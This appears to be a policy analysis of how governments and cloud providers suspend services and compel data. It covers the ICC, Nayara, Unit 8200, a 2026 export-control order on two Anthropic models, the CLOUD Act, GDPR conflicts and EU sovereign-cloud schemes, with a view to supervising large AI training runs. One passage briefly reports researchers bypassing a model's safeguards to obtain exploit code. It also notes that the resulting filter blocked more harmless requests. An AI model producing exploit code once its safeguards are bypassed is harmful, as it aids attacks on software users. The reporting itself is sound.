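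On 10 February 2026, Microsoft's Hugh Milward told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the ICC, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off the email. Microsoft later asked Parliament to change the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The two sides agree that one sanctioned official lost an account and do not seem to dispute that the court kept its service. It is still unclear who made the decision, and Microsoft's request weakens its earlier claim that the court did.

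The court then decided to give up all information systems belonging to companies under US jurisdiction, the Russian trade site CNews reported in September 2026. By 25 September the court had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German office suite, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, described a year of changes to build a "buffer" against sanctions.

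Two weeks later, on 9 October, the United States sanctioned the entire court. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, calls this a six-month ultimatum to the court and its supporters. American companies must now freeze any of the court's property they hold and report it to OFAC (Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026). But the same day, OFAC issued a general licence for certain telecommunications and enterprise software transactions with the court (OFAC, *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses*, 2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), relaying a Dutch newspaper, reports that the licence has no end date and lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software.

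So the court lost one official's account under sanctions on an individual, but its American suppliers could keep serving it under far wider sanctions. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, proved less dependable. CNews reported on 21 September that it had already given up its contracts with the court for fear of US sanctions. The executive order allows the United States to sanction foreigners who give material support to a listed person, and a small company may not want to test how officials would apply that.

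On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13 per cent. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara said on 28 July that Microsoft was restricting its access to its own data, tools and products "despite these being acquired under fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

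In a statement quoted by S&P Global, Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions and warned of the consequences for India's energy supply. Nayara owns about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. India had not adopted the sanctions, but Microsoft has large subsidiaries in Europe that must obey them. Microsoft did not publicly explain its legal reasoning. Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reports that Microsoft said it was talking to the European Union about continuing the service.

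Nayara got its services back quickly by petitioning the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law. The court notified Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. WorldECR (2025) reports that the court then closed the case, which Nayara described as a decision in its favour, and allowed the company to return if the problem recurred. Because the services were already back, the case did not settle whether EU law had required the suspension.

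Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reports that Nayara said afterwards that its data were intact and its business had not been interrupted. The company had cut back its refinery's operations during those weeks, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

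### Microsoft's terms of service and the Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Israeli military told the newspaper that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August, and in late September it disabled some of the unit's services.

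No government had ordered this. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Reviewers examined the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the customer's content. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the newspaper's report, including the unit's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

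Microsoft based its decision on signs of the customer's activity and outside testimony about the purpose of that activity. Smith did not say that Microsoft had confirmed what the stored files contained, which it could not have done from these records. He acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented the company from accessing.

Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It acted seven weeks after the first article, so the unit had warning. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that article, and cited intelligence sources who said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. If this is right, Microsoft enforced its terms on its own machines without ending the surveillance.

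### The export-control order to Anthropic

The order to Anthropic in June 2026 took effect within hours. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received the Commerce Department's letter, which applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models remained available.

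The order concerned foreigners, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. The suspension also affected customers who used the model through cloud companies. When Anthropic restored access on its own platforms, it still had to re-enable Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all the other models the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. The government's letter gave no details, and at first Anthropic received only verbal evidence.

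Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported abilities give some public factual basis for the government's worry about foreign military intelligence. But it calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented, and notes that the requirement conflicts with BIS's old advisory opinions on the cloud.

The department reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests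 more often. Access returned on 1 July.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Negotiation restored the model for most users before litigation could. The withdrawal left the legal theory behind the letter in place. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the withdrawal by the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. The department could presumably write another letter if its assessment changed.

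The government has since moved towards reviewing models before release, but has not published the terms. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the government's framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with other governments.

### What the cases imply for a rule on AI training

None of these customers lost service for breaking a rule on AI training.

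| Case | Time before service stopped | Evidence used | Who lost service | Restoration | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Three months or less after the sanctions | A name on the sanctions list | One official | None reported | Moved to Proton; the court later replaced Microsoft's software |
| Nayara, 2025 | Ten days or less after the sanctions | A name on the sanctions list | The whole company | Within two days of the court's notice | Sued and returned to Microsoft |
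| Unit 8200, 2025 | Seven weeks after the press report | Business records and press reports | Users of certain subscriptions | None announced | Reportedly planned to move to AWS |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | The same day as the order | A government letter without details | All users of two models | After 19 days | Some users had other Anthropic models to fall back on |

The cases show that a large technology company can act within hours and across borders, but not that it can recognise a forbidden training run, because three of the suspensions began with a government's decision about a name or a product. The Israeli case was the only one in which the company had to investigate how a customer was using its machines, and that took seven weeks even with journalists' help. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 29,200 H100s takes 100 days at the utilisation assumed earlier, so a seven-week review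 that started with the run would end when it was about half finished.

A late suspension would still have some effect. If a provider stopped that run after 80 days, the developer would need another 14 million chip-hours to complete it. This would take about 58 days on 10,000 rented H100s, but more than two years on the 757 that fit under the remote access threshold. The value of the suspension therefore depends on whether the developer can find another large cluster and whether the provider has also frozen the checkpoint.

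A cloud provider could probably target a suspension more precisely than Anthropic could, because few of its customers rent thousands of chips and it can know each of them. Anthropic had to deal with a vast number of people whose nationality it didn't know. The provider loses this advantage if the customer rents through a reseller.

Suspending a customer by mistake would also be expensive. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, 29,200 idle H100s cost about $1.4 million a day, or $27 million over 19 days, the length of Anthropic's suspension. The developer could resume from its last checkpoint, so most of the loss would be time and rent. A short pause is therefore easier to defend than closing the account, especially when the only evidence is a classifier's output based on the chips' power use.

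### Continuity pledges

European customers have asked American providers what they would do if the US government ordered them to suspend service. In April 2025 Smith promised that Microsoft would contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary, and would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. Microsoft also planned to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to arrange for European partners to keep services running if it lost in court.

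A provider's promise to litigate gives the customer some protection. It commits the provider to spend money on the customer's behalf, and a judge may suspend a doubtful order while the case continues. The promise also makes a secret arrangement with the government harder to justify afterwards.

But it does not commit Microsoft to disobeying a US order, and a valid order binds the company from the moment it takes effect. Anthropic complied with the June order the same evening, although it thought the order was mistaken. Unless a court intervened that quickly, a European ministry could lose its service and learn months later that the order had been unlawful.

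The pledge also describes a suspension of cloud operations in Europe, which would be unusually broad. Governments are more likely to order a provider to stop serving one customer, as with the ICC prosecutor, and Microsoft could comply with such an order while keeping its European data centres open.

The backup code would help a partner run existing systems for a time. The partner would still need security updates, spare parts and trained staff, and the United States could threaten it with sanctions as well. ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the court although no American company owned it. Some sovereign cloud designs put a European company in charge of operations from the start, but the same threat applies to them.

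### Whether use of the power weakens it

With each suspension, other customers see more of the risk of depending on an American provider. If they leave, the US government can no longer reach them through that provider, even in a later case where it has better grounds. The ICC is the clearest example. After an order against one person, it spent more than a year replacing American software. Anderson (2026) reports in *US sanctions* that the scholar Benjamin Thorne suggests the US administration may see the court as an "institutional pilot", and other international bodies may prepare for the same treatment.

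RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, made a similar argument about the Anthropic order, warning that limits on American models could hand foreign sales to Chinese competitors. The secrecy increases that risk, because customers cannot plan around a standard they have never seen. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that the United States has enormous power over these models but no coherent framework for when to use it.

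Large AI workloads, however, are much harder to move than email. Transferring the data is a minor obstacle. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, takes about nine days to move over a 10-gigabit connection. At an illustrative price of five cents per gigabyte, the transfer costs $50,000, about as much as renting 1,000 H100s for a day. The developer's main problem is finding the chips, because few providers have 29,000 free H100s in one place. The developer may also have to adapt its software to a different network and storage system, then test everything again.

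A developer that moves from AWS to a European cloud may still be subject to American authority. Orders to AWS would no longer affect it, but the European company probably rents out Nvidia chips, to which US export controls still apply.

This reply is convincing for a developer in the middle of a training run, but much less so over several years. Contracts expire and chips become obsolete, and at each renewal a customer can place its next cluster elsewhere without moving the old one. Governments and public institutions will probably leave first, because they often have modest workloads and strong political reasons to go. The United States would then keep its leverage over the large AI developers for some time while losing influence over smaller customers.

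The damage a suspension does to trust should also depend on the reason for it. A company in Munich that trains no large models has little to fear if its provider suspends only customers who exceed a published threshold. It has more to fear from an order based on a political dispute or an unpublished letter, because it could not tell from its own conduct whether it might be suspended next.

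## US orders for data held abroad and the laws that forbid compliance

The CLOUD Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if the data is abroad. European and Chinese laws restrict such disclosures, so a provider may be unable to obey one government without breaking another's law. The Act gives no one the power to suspend a customer, though Europeans who worry that the US government could switch off their cloud services often blame it.

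### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails in a Microsoft account in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin. The government argued that a company under a US court's authority must produce whatever it controls, and that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving America. Microsoft replied that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not authorise searches in Ireland, and that the government could ask the Irish authorities for help under a treaty.

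A district court sided with the government in 2014, and an appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but before it ruled, Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act, which became law on 23 March. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and the Court dismissed the case as moot in April.

The data's location was an awkward basis for deciding such cases because some providers constantly move data between countries or store parts of one message in several, as the US government's *Comments on Proposed EDPB Guidelines 02/2024* (2025) points out. Investigators may then not be able to tell which country to ask, even though the provider can open the whole file from its head office.

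### Possession, custody or control

The central provision of the CLOUD Act, in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to "preserve, backup, or disclose" customers' communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Swire (2020) explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that control therefore replaced location as the deciding factor.

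The Act does not define control. In other disputes over documents, some US courts have asked whether a company has the legal right to obtain them, and others whether it can obtain them in practice. An American parent company that administers its German subsidiary's servers from Seattle would probably meet both tests. The answer is less clear if the subsidiary's own staff run the servers and can refuse the parent's requests.

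A foreign provider, such as a French cloud company, can also come under US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States. The statute expressly lists foreign services among those that may contest an order.

The CLOUD Act applies to orders under the Stored Communications Act, whose requirements vary by type of data. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), the government can use a subpoena, which needs no advance approval from a judge, to get a customer's name, address, session times, network address, payment details, and length and type of service. For other records, it needs at least a court order, unless the customer consents. To get that order, it must give the court "specific and articulable facts" indicating that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.

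The US government generally needs a warrant to obtain the contents of stored files. The statute still allows a subpoena or court order for some contents if the customer receives notice, but in practice the Justice Department uses warrants.

### Why the CLOUD Act cannot stop a training run

The Act covers only disclosure, so it does not require providers to collect new information. For example, if AWS never asked who owns a customer, it has no ownership record to hand over.

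The provider also does not have to monitor workloads. A court can order it to produce power readings it has kept, but the Act does not require it to install meters. Separate wiretap statutes govern the collection of communications as they happen.

A preservation request is the closest the Act comes to a freeze. It requires a provider to keep existing evidence for 90 days while the government seeks a court order, and the government can renew it for another 90. AWS might have to keep a copy of a customer's latest model checkpoint, but the customer could continue training from the original.

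Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, reported in 2026 that people had mischaracterised the Act as a new surveillance authority. The Act made clear that the data's location does not matter, but it left the standard of proof and the procedure for compelling data unchanged.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is closer to what many critics have in mind. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad for intelligence purposes and compel US providers to help. A special court approves the programme's rules and the categories of intelligence, but does not issue a warrant for each target. Collection can continue over time and is normally kept secret from the target. However, the law does not give the government a general power to make providers investigate their customers' owners or suspend customers' accounts.

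### The motion to quash and the missing EU agreement

The CLOUD Act gives a provider a special way to contest an order that conflicts with foreign law. Within 14 days, the provider can ask the court to quash or modify the order if the provider reasonably believes that the customer is neither a "United States person" nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a qualifying foreign government. The court then weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the information in a less harmful way.

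A foreign government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object under its own law. The motion also covers only the contents of communications, so a provider could not use it to protect usage logs or ownership records, even if an agreement were in force.

A provider can still invoke comity, the older principle that courts should take account of other countries' laws and interests, but the outcome is uncertain. In a 1987 case about a French law against disclosing evidence, the Supreme Court held that such laws do not deprive American courts of the power to order disclosure.

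Only the United Kingdom and Australia have agreements in force with the United States that let authorities on each side send orders directly to providers in the other country. The British agreement took effect on 3 October 2022, and the two governments renewed it in November 2024, according to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, an analysis of what such an agreement would mean for Canada.

The U.S. Code sets the terms a foreign government must accept in an agreement with the United States. Its orders must concern serious crime, name a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a court or other independent authority. They may not target Americans. Congress has 180 days to block an agreement, and the Attorney General must review it every five years. Such orders would be of little use for supervising AI training in general. A European regulator could ask AWS about one suspect's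 account, but could not demand a list of every customer running more than 10²⁶ operations.

An agreement also cannot require providers to be able to decrypt data. But Lawfare reported that the United Kingdom had used its agreement to support a decryption demand against Apple.

EU ministers authorised negotiations with the US in June 2019, according to *EU Ministers Approve Negotiating Mandates on Law Enforcement Access to Digital Evidence* (2019), a statement by the technology industry association CCIA. The talks then paused for several years while the EU worked on its own rules for electronic evidence, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. In January 2025 the US government described the talks as under way. They have since stopped again, which DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) attributes to political events in 2026.

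Without an agreement, the official route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain evidence under its own law. The EU and the United States have had a treaty for this since 2010. According to EUbusiness, the procedure is often too cumbersome and slow for electronic evidence.

### Two European laws and a Chinese one

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about identifiable people. Under Article 48, a demand for such data from a foreign court or authority is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article does not affect the GDPR's other legal grounds for sending data abroad.

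The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, sets out how companies should respond to these demands in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). The guidelines require one justification for disclosing the data and another for sending it outside the EU, and a foreign order does not in itself provide either. If a treaty lets governments request evidence from each other, a company in the EU should generally refer the foreign authority to that treaty.

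According to the guidelines, Article 48 does not apply when a US authority serves its order on the provider's American parent company and the parent then asks its EU subsidiary for the data. The subsidiary still needs both justifications to transfer the data to the parent.

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send personal data to participating American firms, may provide the second justification. But the framework depends partly on US promises about redress for Europeans. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that European officials worry about how reliable those promises are and that European courts will probably decide whether the framework survives.

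The first justification is harder to find. The GDPR allows disclosure to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU law or the law of a member state, which can include a treaty. A company might instead claim a legitimate interest in obeying the US order. The EDPB accepts this only in exceptional circumstances, and in an earlier opinion on the CLOUD Act it said that individuals' rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding foreign penalties. Breaking the GDPR's rules on transfers can cost a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

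Much of what an AI regulator would want is not personal data. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since 12 September 2025, protects non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Article 32 requires providers to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law, as quoted in *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data*, a guide by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

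A provider may comply with a foreign order that rests on an international agreement. Otherwise, it must check that the foreign legal system requires the issuing authority to make the order specific, give reasons for it and show that it is proportionate. It must also check that a court there can review its objections and take account of interests protected by EU law. The provider may disclose only the minimum necessary.

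The provider must also tell the customer about the order before complying, unless the order serves law enforcement and a warning would jeopardise the investigation, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *International governmental access to data*. If the provider thinks the order could affect the security or defence of the EU or a member state, it must ask the responsible national authority for an opinion. If the authority doesn't reply within a month, the provider may refuse the order.

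The Data Act applies to foreign providers with customers in the EU, so Article 32 applies even if the order is served on the American parent. But the article does not protect data held outside the EU. If AWS keeps the billing records for its European customers in Virginia, a US authority can obtain them without triggering it.

In its comments on the draft guidelines, the US government asked the EDPB to remove any suggestion that such orders might violate international law. It noted that Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain let their own authorities demand data held elsewhere, and that the EU's e-Evidence Regulation allows orders "regardless of the location of data". That regulation was due to apply from August 2026 (van der Wolk and Alam, 2026, *How New E-Evidence Rules Will Affect EU-US Data Transfers*). The comparison weakens the European case against the principle of the CLOUD Act,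 but it does not help a provider that must comply with the GDPR today. The final guidelines still quote the GDPR's warning that foreign laws of this kind may breach international law.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Violators risk fines of up to 5 million yuan and, in serious cases, the loss of their business licence.

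Chinese law could complicate the US rule of January 2026 on sales of chips such as the H200 to China. Under the rule, a cloud company in Shanghai that buys the chips must give the exporter a list of its remote users, which the exporter passes to BIS. If Chinese officials regard BIS as a law-enforcement body, the company may need their permission to send the list. The officials could then decide which customers the United States learns about, or refuse permission and stop the sale.

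### A training run in Frankfurt

Suppose a German software company rents 2,000 H100s in AWS's Frankfurt region to train a language model. The chips have a combined TPP of about 31.7 million, well above the remote access rule's threshold of 12 million. The company's contract is with AWS's Luxembourg subsidiary. US officials suspect that its ultimate parent is in Shanghai and want to see the company's usage logs and ownership records.

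The records fall under different laws. A bill for 1.44 million chip-hours in a month is non-personal data because it identifies nobody, but it can be used to estimate how much computation was done, which is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision. The names and network addresses of the engineers who logged in are personal data, as is a copy of an owner's passport. An ownership chart probably contains both kinds, because it lists companies and the individuals behind them.

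| Record | Minimum US legal process | EU law, if AWS holds the record in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Company name, payments, type of service | Subpoena | Data Act |
| Engineers' session times and network addresses | Subpoena | GDPR |
| Power readings and detailed usage logs | Court order in a criminal investigation | Data Act, unless they identify users |
| Ownership chart | Court order in a criminal investigation | Data Act for companies, GDPR for individuals |
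| Training code, data and checkpoints | Generally a warrant | Data Act, and GDPR for any personal data |

If federal prosecutors suspect that the customer obtained the chips through false statements, they can get a criminal warrant from a judge and serve it on AWS in Seattle. AWS must then produce every listed record that it controls, including those in Frankfurt. It cannot use the CLOUD Act's special motion, because the EU has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and the prosecutors want records rather than the contents of communications. AWS can ask the judge to consider comity, but if the judge refuses, it must comply or risk contempt of court.

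AWS could probably hand over the chip-hour figures without breaking the Data Act. The warrant concerns one suspect, a judge has examined its grounds, and a US court can hear AWS's objections. The customer could still argue that disclosure would expose its trade secrets, or that comity gives European interests too little weight. AWS might not have to warn the customer first, since the request serves a criminal investigation.

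The engineers' names and the owner's passport are a more serious problem. Article 48 does not apply, because the prosecutors approached the parent, but the Luxembourg subsidiary still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to send the files to Seattle. The Data Privacy Framework may permit the transfer without supplying that basis. AWS could ask the prosecutors to accept the chip-hours for now and seek the personal data through the treaty, but they would have no obligation to agree.

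Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no criminal case yet and only wants to know whether AWS needs an export licence for a customer, so it sends AWS a letter asking for the customer's records. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids public cloud providers such as AWS to give customer records to a US government body voluntarily, even if the customer is foreign.

BIS could subpoena the customer's name, session times and payments but, on the statute's plain wording, not the ownership chart or the detailed logs. For those, it would need the customer's consent or a criminal investigation in which a court could order disclosure. BIS might reply that the chart and logs are AWS's own export records, which the EAR require companies to keep and produce. There was little reason to test this argument before the remote access rule, because ordinary cloud rental did not count as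 exporting.

European law would also be harder to comply with than in the case of a warrant. Article 48 covers requests from administrative authorities as well as courts, so it would apply if BIS wrote directly to the Luxembourg subsidiary. Under the Data Act, AWS would have to decide whether a broad request is specific and proportionate enough. It would probably have to warn the customer, unless BIS could show that a warning would jeopardise law enforcement. If the German company trains models for the German armed forces, AWS would also have to consult the German authorities, and BIS's deadline might expire before they answered.

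AWS applies for a licence to bring another 2,000 H100s to Frankfurt for this customer. BIS grants it on condition that AWS reports the customer's chip-hours and owners every three months. AWS can refuse the condition, but then it cannot supply the chips. If it accepts, it must collect and report information that does not exist yet, which the CLOUD Act could not have required.

AWS can write the customer's consent to disclosure into the rental contract. That satisfies the Stored Communications Act and removes most objections about trade secrets. But a corporate customer cannot consent for its engineers or individual shareholders, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) doubts that consent is usually a suitable basis for disclosures to foreign authorities. The EDPB also says a company cannot rely on legitimate interest to store personal data it has no business need for, just in case the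 police want it.

BIS could avoid most of the conflict by asking only for chip-hours and the names of corporate owners. This would usually be enough to apply the remote access rule, though not if an individual secretly controlled the parent company through nominees. A licence condition limited to these two items is the least likely of the three methods to break European law, and the only one that provides information throughout the training run. But it works only while the operator needs new chips.

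### How often the conflict occurs

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. He added that Microsoft contests unfounded requests and tries to refer the requesting authorities to the customer.

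The answer followed directly from the text of the CLOUD Act, although many Europeans took it as an admission. A lawyer for AWS or Google would have had to give the same answer, because a French subsidiary cannot control what a US court requires of its parent.

Amazon and Microsoft report that they have rarely, if ever, given US authorities content that business customers store abroad. Amazon began reporting in 2020 how often it discloses to the US government content that business or government customers store outside the United States, and in 2025 it said there had been no such disclosures since then. Microsoft receives several thousand demands from US law enforcement every six months, mostly about consumer accounts. Its reports have shown very few cases in which a warrant led it to disclose content that a foreign business customer stored abroad.

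These figures are of little use in the Frankfurt case because they count only disclosures of content, which excludes usage logs and ownership records. AWS could disclose every chip-hour the German company used and still report zero. Providers are also allowed to publish the number of national-security demands they receive only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, so readers cannot tell a low number from zero.

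The numbers are also low because police have usually looked for an individual's emails or photographs, and could often ask a company directly when they needed its files. The remote access rule gives BIS a reason to ask about large business customers and to seek the records that the published counts leave out. If BIS enforces the rule actively, conflicts over these records may become more common even if the number of warrants for content stays near zero.

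The political dispute has grown even without more cases. On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign governments by 19 December, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026). Rubio complained that foreign governments were using concerns about the Act to justify policies that could shut American companies out of public contracts. He cited French and EU plans for cloud services protected from foreign orders, and debates in Malaysia.

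According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), US diplomats are to stress that US orders are subject to Justice Department oversight and judicial review, that many countries have similar laws, and that China's laws offer no comparable protection. These points are reasonable for criminal warrants but less reassuring for export controls, which are harder to challenge in court.

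A ministry choosing a cloud provider has reason to consider more than the number of past disclosures. It may sign a contract for five or ten years and might never learn of a secret order, and a single disclosure of defence plans could matter more than thousands of ordinary police requests. For a company that stores routine invoices, the number of past disclosures is a good reason not to pay much extra for protection.

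## European cloud certification and sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed so that a foreign government cannot read its data or shut it down through an order to the provider. European governments have argued for years about whether an American-owned cloud can qualify, and whether public bodies should have to buy sovereign clouds. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a legislative proposal of 3 June, three non-EU hyperscalers control more than 70 per cent of the European market. EU providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

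### The deadlock over EUCS

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created voluntary certificates for digital products and services, with basic, substantial and high levels of assurance. The Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to draft a scheme for cloud services (EUCS), and ENISA published the first version in December 2020. This version dealt mainly with technical security. On foreign law, it required only that providers tell customers where their data was kept and which countries' laws applied.

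France wanted protection from those laws, and from 2022 the drafts included it. To be certified at the highest level, a provider would have had to have its headquarters in the EU, store customers' data there and run the service there. No company from outside the EU could have held effective control over it, which included the power to block decisions. In 2023 ENISA moved these conditions into a separate tier at the top of the scheme, so that American companies could still reach the tier below. The draft of March 2024 dropped them and went back to disclosure. National experts discussed that draft that spring without voting on it, and the Commission has still not adopted the scheme.

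France argues that a "high" certificate should protect data from foreign court orders as well as hacking, because that level is meant to withstand attackers with great skill and resources, which in practice includes foreign states. A state that can get data with a court order doesn't need to hack, so a certificate that covered only hacking would give a ministry a false sense of security. Encryption often doesn't solve this, because most cloud services must decrypt data to work with it. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, sided with France in July 2024 and asked for the immunity requirements to be restored.

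The Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden and several other states opposed the requirements. Their best argument was that excluding companies because of their owners' nationality is a decision about trade and foreign policy, which ministers and elected politicians should make openly. The Cybersecurity Act instead lets the Commission adopt technical schemes with the approval of a committee of national officials. These states also worried that their public bodies would lose services that had no European equivalent.

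European companies disagreed about the immunity requirements. Eighteen of them, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Airbus and OVHcloud, defended the requirements in an April 2024 letter. European cloud providers have an obvious interest in public contracts that Amazon cannot win, but they also have a fair point that they will never reach the hyperscalers' size without large early customers. Associations of European banks and insurers, which buy cloud services, opposed the requirements and wanted to keep their choice of supplier.

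American providers replied that a shareholder's nationality is a poor guide to a service's security, and that local staff and customer-held encryption keys reduce the legal risk at a lower cost. The US Trade Representative listed the requirements as a trade barrier. The US government's strongest argument is that the EU has signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which opens many public contracts to American bidders. The European Commission's 2026 proposal relies on the agreement's exception for protecting public order.

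The opponents were probably right that a technical committee was a poor place to settle the matter, but France was probably also right about the risk. Leaving the matter out of the certificate did nothing to protect a ministry from a foreign order.

### SecNumCloud, the French model

France already had a national standard, SecNumCloud, which its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, uses to examine cloud services. Since March 2022, version 3.2 of the standard has included protection against non-EU law. The provider's registered office, central administration and main establishment must be in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold no more than 24 per cent of the capital or voting rights, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold no more than 39 per cent.

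These shareholders also must not have a veto or choose most of the board. The provider may use foreign suppliers only if they have no practical way to access customers' data and the provider can run the service without them.

ANSSI qualifies individual services, not whole companies. Qualified services include some from Outscale, which belongs to the French software company Dassault Systèmes, and from Cloud Temple. They also include a private cloud from OVHcloud that runs on software from VMware, a subsidiary of the American company Broadcom. In December 2025 ANSSI qualified a service from S3NS, which is controlled by the French defence group Thales and runs Google Cloud's software in its own French data centres. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, plans to do the same with Microsoft's software.

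SecNumCloud thus excludes American owners and operators but allows American technology. It is a workable model only because it allows foreign software, without which French ministries would have far fewer services to choose from. A French law of May 2024 requires state bodies to protect particularly sensitive data in the cloud from access by non-EU authorities. Private companies can decide whether the protection is worth the extra cost.

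### The Commission's framework for its own purchases

In October 2025 the Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which sets conditions for bidders on a tender worth up to €180 million and does not have the force of law. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) uses nearly the same name for the levels in the Cloud and AI Development Act, which are a different system.

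The Commission rates each bidder from 0 to 4 on each of the framework's eight objectives, which range from legal exposure to energy use. At level 0, the bidder is wholly under non-EU control. At level 1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At level 2, EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends heavily on non-EU suppliers. At level 3, non-EU companies have only marginal control. At level 4, the bidder is under complete EU control, is subject only to EU law and has no critical non-EU dependencies.

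The Commission considers where the people with decisive authority over the company are based and whether a foreign government has any way to compel access, but it sets no cap on foreign shareholdings. It also considers export controls and the origin of the chips and their built-in software.

A bidder that misses the minimum level on any objective is rejected. The rest receive a weighted score, in which legal exposure counts for 10 per cent and the supply chain for 20. A company with no points for legal exposure and full marks on everything else would score 90 per cent, so protection from foreign law depends almost entirely on how high the Commission sets the minimum.

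### Two proposals from 2026

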